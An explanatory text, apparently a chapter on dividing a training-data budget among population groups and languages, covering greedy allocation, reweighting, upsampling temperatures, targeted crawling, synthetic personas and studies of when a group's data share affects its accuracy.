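Always sampling from the country where the model performs worst gives all four countries the same performance, but the average is no higher than with equal sampling. Nearly half the budget goes to country 2, where each local image helps only half as much as one in country 1. The strategy selects countries by how badly they are doing, without considering how much another example would help.

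Cai and colleagues' procedure is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it always takes the best next step without planning ahead. The developer chooses a small sum, estimates how much the weighted total would rise if it spent that sum on each group, and spends it on the group with the largest gain. It then retrains the model, updates its estimates and repeats until the money runs out. This requires only the slope of each learning curve at the current point, so it avoids the long extrapolation that made the Goodreads recommendations unstable. Wright's survey algorithms similarly start with one person from each group, then add people one at a time from whichever group would reduce the variance most.

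The researchers prove that the greedy algorithm finds the best allocation if every learning curve rises and gradually flattens, the developer's goal is a weighted sum, and data from one group don't change how much another group's data help. Training a separate model for each group would satisfy the last condition. The deforestation example doesn't satisfy it, but the algorithm still finds the best allocation there. It also came very close to the best allocation in random tests with two to ten groups, provided the steps were small.

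Real learning curves don't always flatten steadily from the start. In Akera and colleagues' Kinyarwanda tests, the first hour of speech slightly raised the word error rate, although 50 hours cut it sharply. A developer who ran the greedy algorithm in one-hour steps and judged by word error rate would have concluded that Kinyarwanda data did harm, and might have spent the rest of the budget on another language. Larger steps would reduce this risk and would also suit speech projects better, since recruiters can't easily start and stop work in a language every few days.

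Cai and colleagues tried the algorithm on a more realistic problem, using people's DNA to predict who will develop a disease. In studies of this kind, 78% of participants have European ancestry and 2% have African ancestry. The researchers simulated the genomes of 200,000 people from each of these groups and assigned the disease to 5% of each group. They measured performance by the average benefit per person from treating those the model classified as high risk.

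The simulation started with 500 samples from each group and a total budget of 5,000. It made prediction easier for people of African ancestry, the opposite of what researchers find with real risk scores. As a result, this group started ahead and improved faster. Going from 500 samples to 5,000 raised its benefit from 1.69 to 2.31, while the European group's rose from 0.16 to 0.45.

Always sampling the worse-served group would have drawn every new sample from the European group, even after the gains there had almost disappeared. Matching the American population also favoured the European group, giving up large gains for people of African ancestry in return for modest gains for people of European ancestry. The greedy algorithm came close to the best possible result over a very wide range of weights. Even with the groups weighted by population, it took more samples from the African group than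 matching the population did, and achieved a higher total benefit.

The simulation shows that a gap in performance is a poor guide to where money will help most. It doesn't show which ancestry real studies should recruit from, because its learning curves depend on how the researchers set it up. Estimating the slopes of these curves was difficult even with simulated data. Performance measurements were so noisy that the researchers fitted a line through the last five and added a random element to each choice. For a large model, retraining after every batch could cost more than a better allocation saves.

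### When each source mixes several groups

The formulas so far assume that a developer can order an hour of B or an image from country 3. Often it can only choose a source, such as a clinic, a website or a recruitment agency, and find out later who the participants are. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) shows how to divide a budget among sources when each has a known mix of groups and a known price.

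They choose the mix of sources with the largest effective sample size, meaning the size of an equally accurate random sample. They define it as

effective sample size = n / Σ (q² / r)

where n is the total number of examples, q is a group's share of the target population and r is its share of the sample. If the sample matches the population, the sum is 1 and every example counts in full. If a group is scarce in the sample, r is small and the sum grows. Dividing each q² by the number of examples from the group, adding up the results and taking the reciprocal gives the same answer, so this is the survey variance from Neyman's problem in another form, with equal spreads.

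In one example, researchers are studying body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active and 75% are inactive. They have $1,000 and can measure people at two clinics. The urban clinic charges $1 a person, but 80% of its patients are active. The rural clinic charges $2 a person, and its patients match the state's proportions of active and inactive adults. Nobody knows whether a patient is active until after the measurement.

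| Plan | Urban patients | Rural patients | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban clinic only | 1,000 | 0 | 346 |
| Half the money at each | 500 | 250 | 478 |
| Rural clinic only, matching the state | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Best mix | 152 | 424 | 529 |

Spending the whole budget at the cheap clinic produces 1,000 measurements, but they give an estimate only as precise as 346 measurements from a sample that matches the state, because just 200 of them come from the inactive majority. The best mix contains about 228 active and 348 inactive people, 76 more in total than the rural sample. Because this mix doesn't match the state's proportions, the researchers have to average each group separately and weight the averages by those proportions.

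At these prices, the gain over matching the population is only about 6% in effective sample size, which reduces the typical error by about 3%. The gain grows as the representative source becomes more expensive. If the rural clinic charged $5 per person, $1,000 would pay for only 200 people there. The best plan would be to use the urban clinic alone, with its effective sample size of 346, because the same money would recruit more inactive people there too.

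Harding and colleagues prove that, when the budget is large, no other plan for estimating averages can do noticeably better in the worst case. Their results suggest the same strategy for training a model to make predictions, but the error they can guarantee there is still higher than the error they can prove is unavoidable.

All of this assumes that outcomes within a group don't depend on the source. An inactive patient at the urban clinic must be as informative about the state's inactive people as an inactive patient at the rural one. This assumption can easily fail for speech and text. Speakers of B who post videos online may be younger than those who don't, talk about different subjects and mix in more A. The Akan recognisers failed on new kinds of speech even though all of them had trained on Akan speakers. A developer can sometimes make the assumption hold by defining narrower groups,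 such as older speakers of B talking about money, but then it needs to know each narrow group's share of every source.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, drop the assumption. They suppose that a cheap source differs from the target population through many small, random shifts, whose overall size is s. In their model, n examples from this source are worth about

1 / (s + 1/n)

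examples from the target population. If s is 0.001, then 1,000 cheap examples are worth 500 good ones, and no number of cheap examples is ever worth more than 1,000. The developer should buy cheap data only until the next dollar would do more good if it went on the target population. If cheap examples cost a quarter as much as good ones, that point comes at 1/s, or 1,000 examples here. Crawled data cost so little that a developer should use far more of them, but the ceiling stays the same.

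A team can estimate the size of the shift from background information, such as average age and education, before paying to collect outcome data. In one test, researchers wanted to predict Californians' incomes but had data on only 30 Californians. Their method ranked New York and New Jersey as more useful sources of extra data than Pennsylvania or Ohio, and models trained with data from the higher-ranked states predicted Californian incomes better. The method works well when populations differ in many small ways, and less well when a source systematically leaves people out. If older people are missing from the web, for example, the shift isn't random, and s may understate the harm.

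### Average benefit, a minimum standard or equal performance

Even with better estimates of costs and learning curves, a developer still has to decide whose errors matter most. It might want the lowest average error, a minimum standard for every group, or equal performance. In the two-language country, suppose an hour of data costs $100 in A and $1,000 in B, the budget is $100,000, and the removable error in each language is again 1,000 divided by its hours.

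| Goal | Hours of A | Hours of B | Removable error in A | Removable error in B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 487 | 51 | 2.1 points | 19.5 points | 3.8 points |
| No more than 15 points in either language | 333 | 67 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| Equal error | 91 | 91 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The minimum standard lowers error for B speakers by 4.5 points and raises it for A speakers by about one. Equal error lowers it for B speakers by another 4 points, but nearly quadruples A speakers' removable error. The case for equal error is much stronger when an hour of data costs the same for each group. With 1,000 hours to divide at equal prices, switching from the split with the lowest average error to the one with equal error raised the population average only from 1.6 to 2.0 points.

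Cai and colleagues warn that a strong preference for equality can leave everyone worse off. If a developer penalizes differences between groups heavily enough, it will prefer performance of 1, 1 and 1 in three groups to performance of 2, 3 and 4. They suggest adding up the logarithms of the groups' performance instead. This puts more value on gains for the worst-served groups, but the total always rises when every group improves.

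*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots et al., 2023) argues that there is no single correct way to divide a limited budget, and that one way to choose is to ask the people affected. The researchers asked 144 Americans about an invented city that pays for rides to court so that people don't go to jail for missing a hearing. Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. In a simulation, the most efficient plan got 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides lowered the gain to 710 people. Only 19% of respondents chose the most efficient plan. The most common choice was to match the city's population, and many people wanted to give Black residents a larger share than the efficient plan did. The sample was small and the question wasn't about training data, but most respondents were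 willing to give up some total benefit for a more even distribution.

A developer that sets an allocation is choosing between these goals, even if it never discusses them. Cai and colleagues suggest that auditors use the framework to check whether a dataset fits the priorities they think it should serve. With p = 1 and equal σ, one can also work backwards from an allocation to the weights that would justify it. In the last table, equal error is the best choice only if a point of error matters 90 times as much for a speaker of B as for a speaker of A. For the minimum standard, the ratio is 3.6. The developer who spent $860,000 on 5,000 hours of A and 100 of B in effect treated an error for a speaker of B as about one four-hundredth as important as the same error for a speaker of A.

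## Adjusting cheap data instead of collecting more

A developer who can't afford to collect the best allocation can try to get the same result from cheap data. The four main methods are to give the scarce group's examples more weight, show them to the model more often, search the web more thoroughly for relevant pages, or have a language model write the missing examples. All four usually cost far less than recording people, but they can only draw on what somebody has already written or said.

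### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps the existing dataset and gives each example a weight, which multiplies its contribution to the error that training reduces. Rolf and colleagues use the standard formula:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the dataset

Suppose the developer in the two-language country has 1,000 hours of transcribed speech, 990 in A and 10 in B, with one speaker per hour. Speakers of A are 90% of the population, so each hour of A gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.91. Each hour of B gets 0.1 / 0.01, or 10. The 10 hours of B then count as 100 and the 990 hours of A count as 900, which matches the population.

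The weighted error is correct on average but can be far off in any one dataset. Each speaker of B counts as much as 11 speakers of A, so an inaccurate transcript in B affects the weighted error 11 times as much as one in A. For estimating an average, the effective sample size of these 1,000 hours is only about 550. With only one hour of B, that hour's weight would be 100 and the effective sample size would fall to about 92. With no B, the weight can't be computed because the formula divides by zero.

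Rolf and colleagues prove that if errors are equally variable in every group, collecting data in the intended mix is better than weighting a dataset of the same size to match it. Both give the same expected result, but the unweighted data gives it with less variance.

They also tried weighting on real data. It made little difference when they predicted which students would earn a certificate in an online course or which adults earned more than $50,000 a year, and it made predictions of Goodreads ratings worse. Across their datasets, adjustments of this kind helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data, and helped less as the mix improved.

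### Why weights can stop working

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influenced deep networks early in training but had less and less effect as training continued, as long as the network could classify every training example correctly. A small re-test, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern.

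The cause is the usual loss function, the formula that turns a model's mistakes into a number for training to reduce. Once the network classifies an example correctly, the loss on it is roughly e^(−m), where the margin m measures how confidently correct the network is. Multiplying by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the margin, which is a large change when the margin is 3 but negligible when it is 50. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep increasing its margins, so the weights gradually stop mattering.

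Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, showed that the weights lose their effect because of the loss function, not the size of the network. They restored the effect by using losses that shrink more slowly as the margin grows. For example, if the loss were 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 10 would be equivalent to dividing the margin by 10, however large the margin was. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large values inside the network also restores some of the effect, but they saw no principled way to choose the strength of the penalty.

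Fading should be more of a problem in fine-tuning, where a network may go over a small dataset many times. In pretraining, a language model sees most of its text once and never learns to predict all of it correctly.

### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group has the highest average error, instead of fixing the weights in advance. During training, the program repeatedly measures each group's error and shifts weight towards the group with the highest error. Unlike the method that Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues used, group DRO requires the developer to know which group each example belongs to.

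In Rolf and colleagues' two image tasks, group DRO reduced the groups' errors more than sampling the scarce group more often did. It sometimes lowered the population's average error too. In the task of telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, it did so when fewer than a fifth of the training images came from patients aged 55 or over.

But group DRO gives more weight to a group that is doing badly, whatever the reason. If B's error rate is high because its transcripts are wrong, the method will put more and more weight on wrong transcripts. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, the dataset's composition affected performance more consistently than the training method did.

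### Repeating small languages

Developers of multilingual models often upsample languages with little text, which means showing the model the same text several times. Showing it a page ten times is much like reweighting that page to count ten times as much. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) proves that the two methods are equivalent if every training step uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small random batches, and in that setting models learned faster with upsampling because the training steps were less erratic.

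The usual rule sets each language's share of training as

share ∝ (amount of text)^(1/τ)

where τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1, each language gets the share it has in the corpus. Higher temperatures bring the shares closer together. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, list the temperatures of five earlier models, which range from 1.43 to 3.33. Xue and colleagues used 3.33 for mT5, which means raising each language's size to the power of 0.3.

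Chung and colleagues report how much text an updated version of the mC4 corpus has in each language. The last column below assumes a training run of a trillion tokens, or about four trillion characters.

| Language | Characters in the corpus | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 3.33 | Times the model reads the text at τ = 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,396 billion | 46.6% | 5.75% | 0.02 |
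| Bengali | 34 billion | 0.12% | 0.95% | 1.1 |
| Swahili | 4.1 billion | 0.014% | 0.51% | 5 |
| Yoruba | 0.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.24% | 32 |

The corpus has about 3,300 times as much English as Swahili, but the rule reduces that ratio to 11 in training. Training covers about 2% of the English once and all of the Yoruba 32 times. In the original mC4, which had less Yoruba, the same rule repeated the smallest languages more than 100 times.

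With that much repetition, a model starts to overfit, meaning that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting new text in the language. Chung and colleagues saw no obvious overfitting on Yoruba in a model with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), but they saw clear overfitting in one with 13 billion. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise private information.

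A different proposed rule, UniMax, divides training equally among languages but caps how many times the model trains on any text. It was tested on questions in nine languages.

| Sampling rule, 13-billion-parameter model | English | Swahili | Average of nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to available text | 79.1 | 85.2 | 82.2 |
| τ = 3.33 | 77.8 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| UniMax | 78.1 | 86.6 | 84.4 |

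UniMax cut English from almost half of the training text to about 1%, yet the English score fell by only one point. But *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that both rules substantially degraded Gamayun, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in its largest languages. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Raising the temperature from 1.43 to 3.33 improved perplexity from 3.55 to 3.22 in a small language but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 in a large one. Gamayun's developers cared more about the large languages, so they stopped upsampling.

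The studies may disagree partly because they tested their models differently. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned their models on question-answering examples in all nine languages before scoring them, which probably hid some of the damage to English, while the Gamayun team measured prediction directly.

*Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (2023) found that when languages with little training data were upsampled, the model overfitted to them before it had finished learning English. Training on English first and then adding the other languages gave better results in Gujarati, Scottish Gaelic and Swahili.

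### How much repetition is useful

The common rule of thumb of at most about four passes over the data comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who repeated the entire dataset. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found that a scarce source can be repeated many more times when the rest of the training text is new. In more than 2,000 training runs, most of them pairing a small amount of text in one language or subject with plentiful English, the best number of passes reached 15 to 20.

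One set of runs used only 50 million tokens of German. A model with 101 million parameters did best when German made up 9.5% of its training text, while one with 539 million did best at 1.9%. The larger model trained on about five times as much text in total, so both trained on the German text about 20 times.

Twenty passes are still worth less than 20 times as much new text. Sedova and colleagues estimate the value of r passes over a text as

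value = size × [1 + k(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))]

where k is a number they fit to the results. If k were 10, 20 passes would be worth 9.5 times the original text, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11 times. Their full formula also has a penalty for giving the scarce source too large a share of training.

By this standard, the Swahili data in the earlier table could be repeated more, and the Yoruba data has already been repeated too many times. But the largest model in these experiments had 805 million parameters, and the best number of passes fell as models grew, so 20 passes may be too many for a much larger model.

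Using slightly worse text can be better than repeating the best text. When Sedova and colleagues used the top 1% of English web pages by quality score as the scarce source, the loss after 30 billion tokens was 2.80, compared with 2.33 for a broader band reaching down to the top 10%. A strict quality filter on a small language may therefore do more harm than good.

### Help from other languages

Upsampling works partly because a model can apply what it learns in one language to another. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) used about 1,000 training runs to compare two ways of coping with scarce Arabic text, adding English text and adjusting the training settings. Adding English improved the model's Arabic more, and the advantage grew with the size of the model.

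English doesn't help every language equally. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) scores how much each of 38 languages helps each of the others. It compares a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another. The score is zero if the second model needs exactly twice as much text to do equally well in the first language, because the other language neither helped nor interfered. The paper measures 80 pairs this way and estimates the rest.

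English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. The typical pair of languages interfered with each other slightly, but less if they shared a script. Pairs with a shared script averaged −0.23, against −0.39 for the rest. When two languages were unrelated, often only one helped the other. If B has its own script and no close relatives online, A will probably help it less than Spanish helps Catalan.

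Adding languages also takes up some of a model's capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that serving four times as many languages without losing quality requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, because training on one language improves results in others on average. They also found that a developer interested in only one language does better to fine-tune an existing multilingual model than to start from scratch, unless there are at least 144 billion tokens to train on, and most small languages have far less text than that.

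### Crawling for a subject

Common Crawl's archive misses many relevant pages, but a developer can search for them. Garg, Zahid and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM system in *Data Scout* that finds websites about a given subject. They tested it on mathematics.

A language model divided mathematics into 26 fields and 405 narrower topics, then wrote 4,816 search queries. Google returned about 181,000 addresses. Removing unsuitable ones, such as paywalled sites and social media, left about 119,000 addresses on 21,937 hosts (a university department's website is often a separate host from the main university site). The team ran test crawls of up to 500 pages on 10,000 of these hosts, and an existing classifier scored the pages. The team then crawled up to 50,000 pages on each of the 1,146 hosts where at least 10% of the pages were good mathematics.

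The deeper crawls collected 9.56 million pages. Of the pages the classifier scored, 21.9% were good mathematics, compared with 0.31% of a random sample from an archive built from Common Crawl. The system therefore fetched about five pages for each good one, while someone filtering the archive would have to check more than 300.

It also found new material, since 63.2% of the 1,000 pages the team checked were missing from Common Crawl. Nearly all of these were on hosts that Common Crawl had already found but hadn't crawled deeply enough. Further training on the new corpus raised a small language model's score on school mathematics problems from 25.6% to 28.7%, almost exactly the same gain as an established mathematics corpus of equal size produced.

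Garg and colleagues don't give a total cost. If each page of ten search results cost half a cent, which is plausible, the queries would have cost about $120, so most of the expense was probably crawling and computing. A developer looking for B would first need a classifier that recognises it, and for many developers this is a bigger obstacle than the cost. A language model that knows little about the country might also write poor queries.

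If it works, a crawl like this might find the tailor's shop page, which few sites link to. It would skip anything she posts on social media. It can't find people who don't write online, however good the queries are. The authors it finds may still be younger and richer than the typical speaker of B.

### Selecting text for a task

A developer can choose more carefully among the pages it already has instead of finding new ones. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple and elsewhere selected web text that resembled benchmark questions.

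They took a sample of 10 million web documents and more than 14,000 questions from the training portions of ten benchmarks. A program converted each document and question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then ranked the documents by how close they were to each question. A document scored well if it ranked highly for any one question. They trained a fast classifier to predict these scores, ran it on the whole collection, and by default kept the top 10% of the text.

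Models trained on this selection reached the same scores as those trained on a strong existing selection with about half as much computing. They did better on nine of the ten benchmarks. But focusing on those benchmarks reduced the models' broader abilities. Choosing text to resemble 39 other benchmarks produced more general models that stayed competitive on the original ten. Small models did best with strict selection, while larger ones benefited from keeping more of the text.

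The same method could use requests from real users instead of benchmark questions. A developer might collect a few thousand requests from speakers of B and use them to select training text from trillions of words, which would cost much less than commissioning new text. The team didn't test this. The method can also only rank existing text, and even the best matches on the web were only moderately similar to the questions. Pages selected to match a market trader's questions might cover market trading but all be written by economists.

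### Synthetic people

A language model can also write the missing data. Ziems and colleagues describe synthetic text as especially useful where real examples are sensitive, as in healthcare, or expensive, as in mathematical reasoning. A developer can also have a model paraphrase existing pages instead of repeating them word for word.

To represent a population, developers often start with personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. Developers draw traits such as age, sex, region and occupation at random from census tables, so the personas have the same mix of traits as the population. A language model expands each set of traits into a biography. Developers then ask a model to write requests or judge answers as that person would. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas is a well-known persona collection.

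The census tables can make the number of older women from each region exactly right, but they don't show what those women would say. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that results will still be biased if the simulated answers within a group differ from those of real people. Suppose 60 of every 100 older speakers of B prefer short replies and the rest prefer long ones. If a model playing these people chooses short replies 95 times out of 100, a chatbot tuned on its answers will serve those who prefer long replies badly.

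There is good evidence that models flatten groups in this way. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave each of 14,000 synthetic respondents the traits of a real person in the European Social Survey, then compared the two groups' answers to 15 questions about attitudes. Among the real people, the traits explained 19% of the variation in answers, and the other 81% was variation among people with the same traits.

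| Variation in answers, as a share of all variation among real people | Explained by the persona's traits |
|---|---|
| Real people | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% |

The models' answers depended on the traits far more than real people's answers did. When asked the same question again, a model varied its answers only 12% as much as real people with the same traits differed from one another. Both models are small and cheap, so stronger ones might do better.

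Adding more detail to the personas doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models' answers with American survey data. In real people, the effects of two traits roughly add up, so the views of older Catholics reflect both their age and their religion. In 75–82% of subgroups, one trait alone explained the models' answers better than the two added together, and a third trait made almost no difference. The models tended to ignore race and religion, the traits that mattered most for real opinions.

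This may explain an apparent conflict with *Necessary for What?* (2026), which found that models make groups look too similar. A model can exaggerate the effect of the one trait it relies on while ignoring differences in other traits. The study found that models understated differences most among religious and ethnic groups, where they sometimes reversed real differences in attitudes.

Some results are more favourable. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites earlier studies in which models partly reproduced how certain groups answer surveys, and says synthetic answers could be used to test a questionnaire before people take it. *Polypersona* (2025) reports that small fine-tuned models wrote survey answers that matched or beat those of larger models. But its measures compared the wording and meaning of texts, so a model could score well without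 reproducing a group's range of opinions.

The developer in the two-language country has a more basic problem, because a language model trained on little text in B will write it badly and can't supply experiences that speakers of B have never written down. Synthetic examples are most trustworthy when someone can check them, as with a mathematics problem, but the developer can only check whether a synthetic opinion is typical of a group by asking the group.

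### How the four compare

| Method | Main cost | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and worst-group training | Almost nothing beyond ordinary training | Wrong proportions among groups already in the data | Groups with very few examples, or with unusual members |
| Upsampling | Training time taken from larger languages | Too little exposure to a language that has some text | Subjects and ways of speaking that the text lacks |
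| Targeted crawling and task-matched selection | Searches, computing and a classifier | Missing subjects and poor matches to known tasks | The absence of people who don't write on the public web |
| Synthetic data | Running a model and checking its output | Shortages of examples that someone can verify | Disagreement within groups, and unrecorded experience |

Collecting even a little more data can make adjustment much easier. The developer with 990 hours of A and 10 of B could buy another 100 hours of B for about $9,800 at the Kenyan project's rate of $98 an hour. B's weight would then fall from 10 to 1, and the effective sample size would double from 550 hours to 1,100.

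## When more data from a group improves results for that group

The budget formulas assume that a group's errors fall as the developer collects more data from it. Errors often do fall, sometimes dramatically, but in several careful experiments a group did no better when its share of the data grew. A developer who pays $100 or more for an hour of speech needs to know which outcome to expect.

### Two cases where collection seems to have worked

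The best-known case concerns software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and, together, a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist classified everyone's skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but more than 60% of each system's errors. Testing on an existing US government set would have revealed little of this problem, because only 4.4% of the people in it were darker-skinned women.

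All three companies then released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018.

| System | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 4.4% |

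Results improved most for the worst-served group and did not get worse for lighter-skinned men. But the re-audit can't show how much of the improvement came from new data. Microsoft simultaneously expanded and revised its training and test data, started collecting new data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. None of the companies published enough detail for outsiders to separate these effects.

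Publicity may have mattered too. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women in August 2018. But nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may also have been improving. The audited companies could also have tuned their systems to this test, since the portraits were public and the paper explained how to assemble them. More accurate gender classification doesn't guarantee better face matching. A later US government study of 189 algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

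*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) describes the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948 with almost entirely white participants. Doctors widely used the study's formula for predicting heart disease, but it was inaccurate for people who weren't white. Researchers later recalculated the weights of the same risk factors using data from racially diverse groups, and the new predictions were about equally accurate across racial groups. Since the risk factors stayed the same, the narrow original sample probably caused much of the gap in accuracy.

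### How small a share is too small

Rolf and colleagues tested the effect of allocation directly. For each of five datasets, they fixed the number of training examples, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and repeated the experiment ten times. They measured the error for each group and for the whole population.

Overall error hardly changed across a wide middle range of allocations, but in the image datasets it rose sharply when one group was nearly absent. In one image task, the model had to tell whether the animal or vehicle in a picture moves by air or on land. Animals and vehicles were the two groups, and overall error climbed when animals made up less than about 10% or more than about 80% of the training pictures. In the skin-lesion task, it climbed when patients aged 55 or over supplied less than about 20% of the pictures. The other three datasets (book reviews, online courses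 and census records) were less sensitive, though the best allocation always included some of each group.

The groups' individual errors changed much more than the average error did. In the middle range of shares, giving one group more of the data improves its accuracy by about as much as it reduces the other's, so the average barely changes. A developer can therefore often shift data towards a badly served group with little loss of overall accuracy.

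The team's fitted curves give a rough idea of how differently groups respond to more of their own data. The exponent p describes how fast part of a group's error falls as data from that group are added. For pictures of animals p was 0.47, so doubling those pictures would cut that part of the error by about 28%. For reviews of history books p was 0.074, and doubling them would cut it by only about 5%.

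Extra data from one source can even make a model slightly worse on data from others. The skin-lesion images came from several studies, and the largest, SONIC, whose images were all benign, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Rolf and colleagues removed the SONIC images and tested the model on images from the other studies. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

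### Groups whose share made no difference

All five of those datasets showed some benefit from a group's own data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked at many more groups and found some that did not benefit.

The researchers used four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not. They trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then split the remaining data into two groups by an attribute such as the patient's sex or the angle of the X-ray. They fine-tuned the model on eleven versions of this data, all the same size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained nine models for each version and fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy.

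The slopes in the three real-world datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that a group's accuracy is 14 percentage points higher when all the fine-tuning data come from that group than when none do. Each row of the table shows the average slope for two groups. The random splits give an idea of the noise.

| Dataset | Groups | Gain from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Men and women | 0.4 points |
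| Chest X-rays | White and non-white patients | −0.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Patients under and over 60 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Front and side views | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Random split | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | Men and women | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Patients under and over 50 | 4.9 |
| Skin lesions | Sources of the images | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −1.0 |
| Online comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 9.4 |
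| Online comments | Race mentioned or not | 3.7 |
| Online comments | Random split | 0.8 |

Sex made almost no difference for chest X-rays but a difference of nearly six points for skin lesions, so a developer can't assume that a trait always matters or never does. The skin model had also been trained on only 2,000 images before fine-tuning, compared with about 33,000 for the X-ray model, so it may have depended more on the new data. When the researchers adjusted only the last layer of each network, the largest average gain fell to two points.

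Every version had the same number of images, so a slope of zero means that another woman's X-ray helps women about as much as another man's would, not that it is worthless. If X-rays from the two groups cost the same, the developer can use whichever are available first.

The slopes were on average about twice as steep from 0% to 10%, and from 90% to 100%, as over the whole range. This fits Rolf and colleagues' finding that the first examples from a missing group matter most. But when Alloula's team fitted the earlier formula, small changes in the data gave very different parameters, probably because some groups didn't improve at all and so had no curve to fit.

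### Predicting which groups will benefit

Alloula and colleagues tested three ideas about which groups gain most from more data, and none worked in all three real-world datasets. The first two, which many developers would guess, are that groups gain more if they have little data or poor results so far. The third is that groups gain more if the thing to be detected is unusually common or rare among them. For example, patients with support devices such as tubes and pacemakers made up less than a quarter of the X-ray data, yet the model did no better on them as their share of the fine-tuning data rose.

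Groups with lower starting accuracy tended to gain more from additional data in the X-rays (a correlation of 0.52) and the online comments (0.93), but not in the skin lesions (0.06). Starting accuracy is therefore a reasonable first clue for a developer with nothing better, but an unreliable basis for spending a large budget.

Alloula and colleagues propose that whether more data from a group helps that group depends on how the pretrained model represents it. A neural network turns each image or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and the network's last layer makes a prediction from those numbers. If X-rays of men and women with the same illness produce similar numbers, a rule learned from the men will also work for the women. If the two groups' numbers fall in different regions, the model needs training examples from both regions to learn how to separate sick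 from healthy patients in each.

The handwritten digits make this easy to check, because the researchers could control everything else. The model had to classify each digit as odd or even. Some digits were red and some green, which didn't affect the answer, and the model represented the two colours almost identically. A model fine-tuned only on red digits worked just as well on green ones. But it represented digits below five differently from the rest, and accuracy on either set fell sharply when that set was missing from the fine-tuning data. All these groups were equally common and had equal starting accuracy, so the usual guesses, group size and starting accuracy, would not have predicted the difference.

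To measure separation, the researchers used the total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups' representations have identical distributions and 1 when they don't overlap at all. They calculated it separately for each correct answer, comparing sick men with sick women and healthy men with healthy women. Groups that were further apart were more sensitive to their share of the data, with correlations between separation and sensitivity of 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch. They also trained a model to keep the groups' representations closer together. Separation fell by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to roughly zero. This suggests that separation causes the sensitivity, although the effect was tiny to begin with.

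### What the theorem guarantees

Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit on how much allocation can matter. Take two models that differ only in the group shares of their fine-tuning data, and let ε be the largest separation between the groups for either correct answer. Then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

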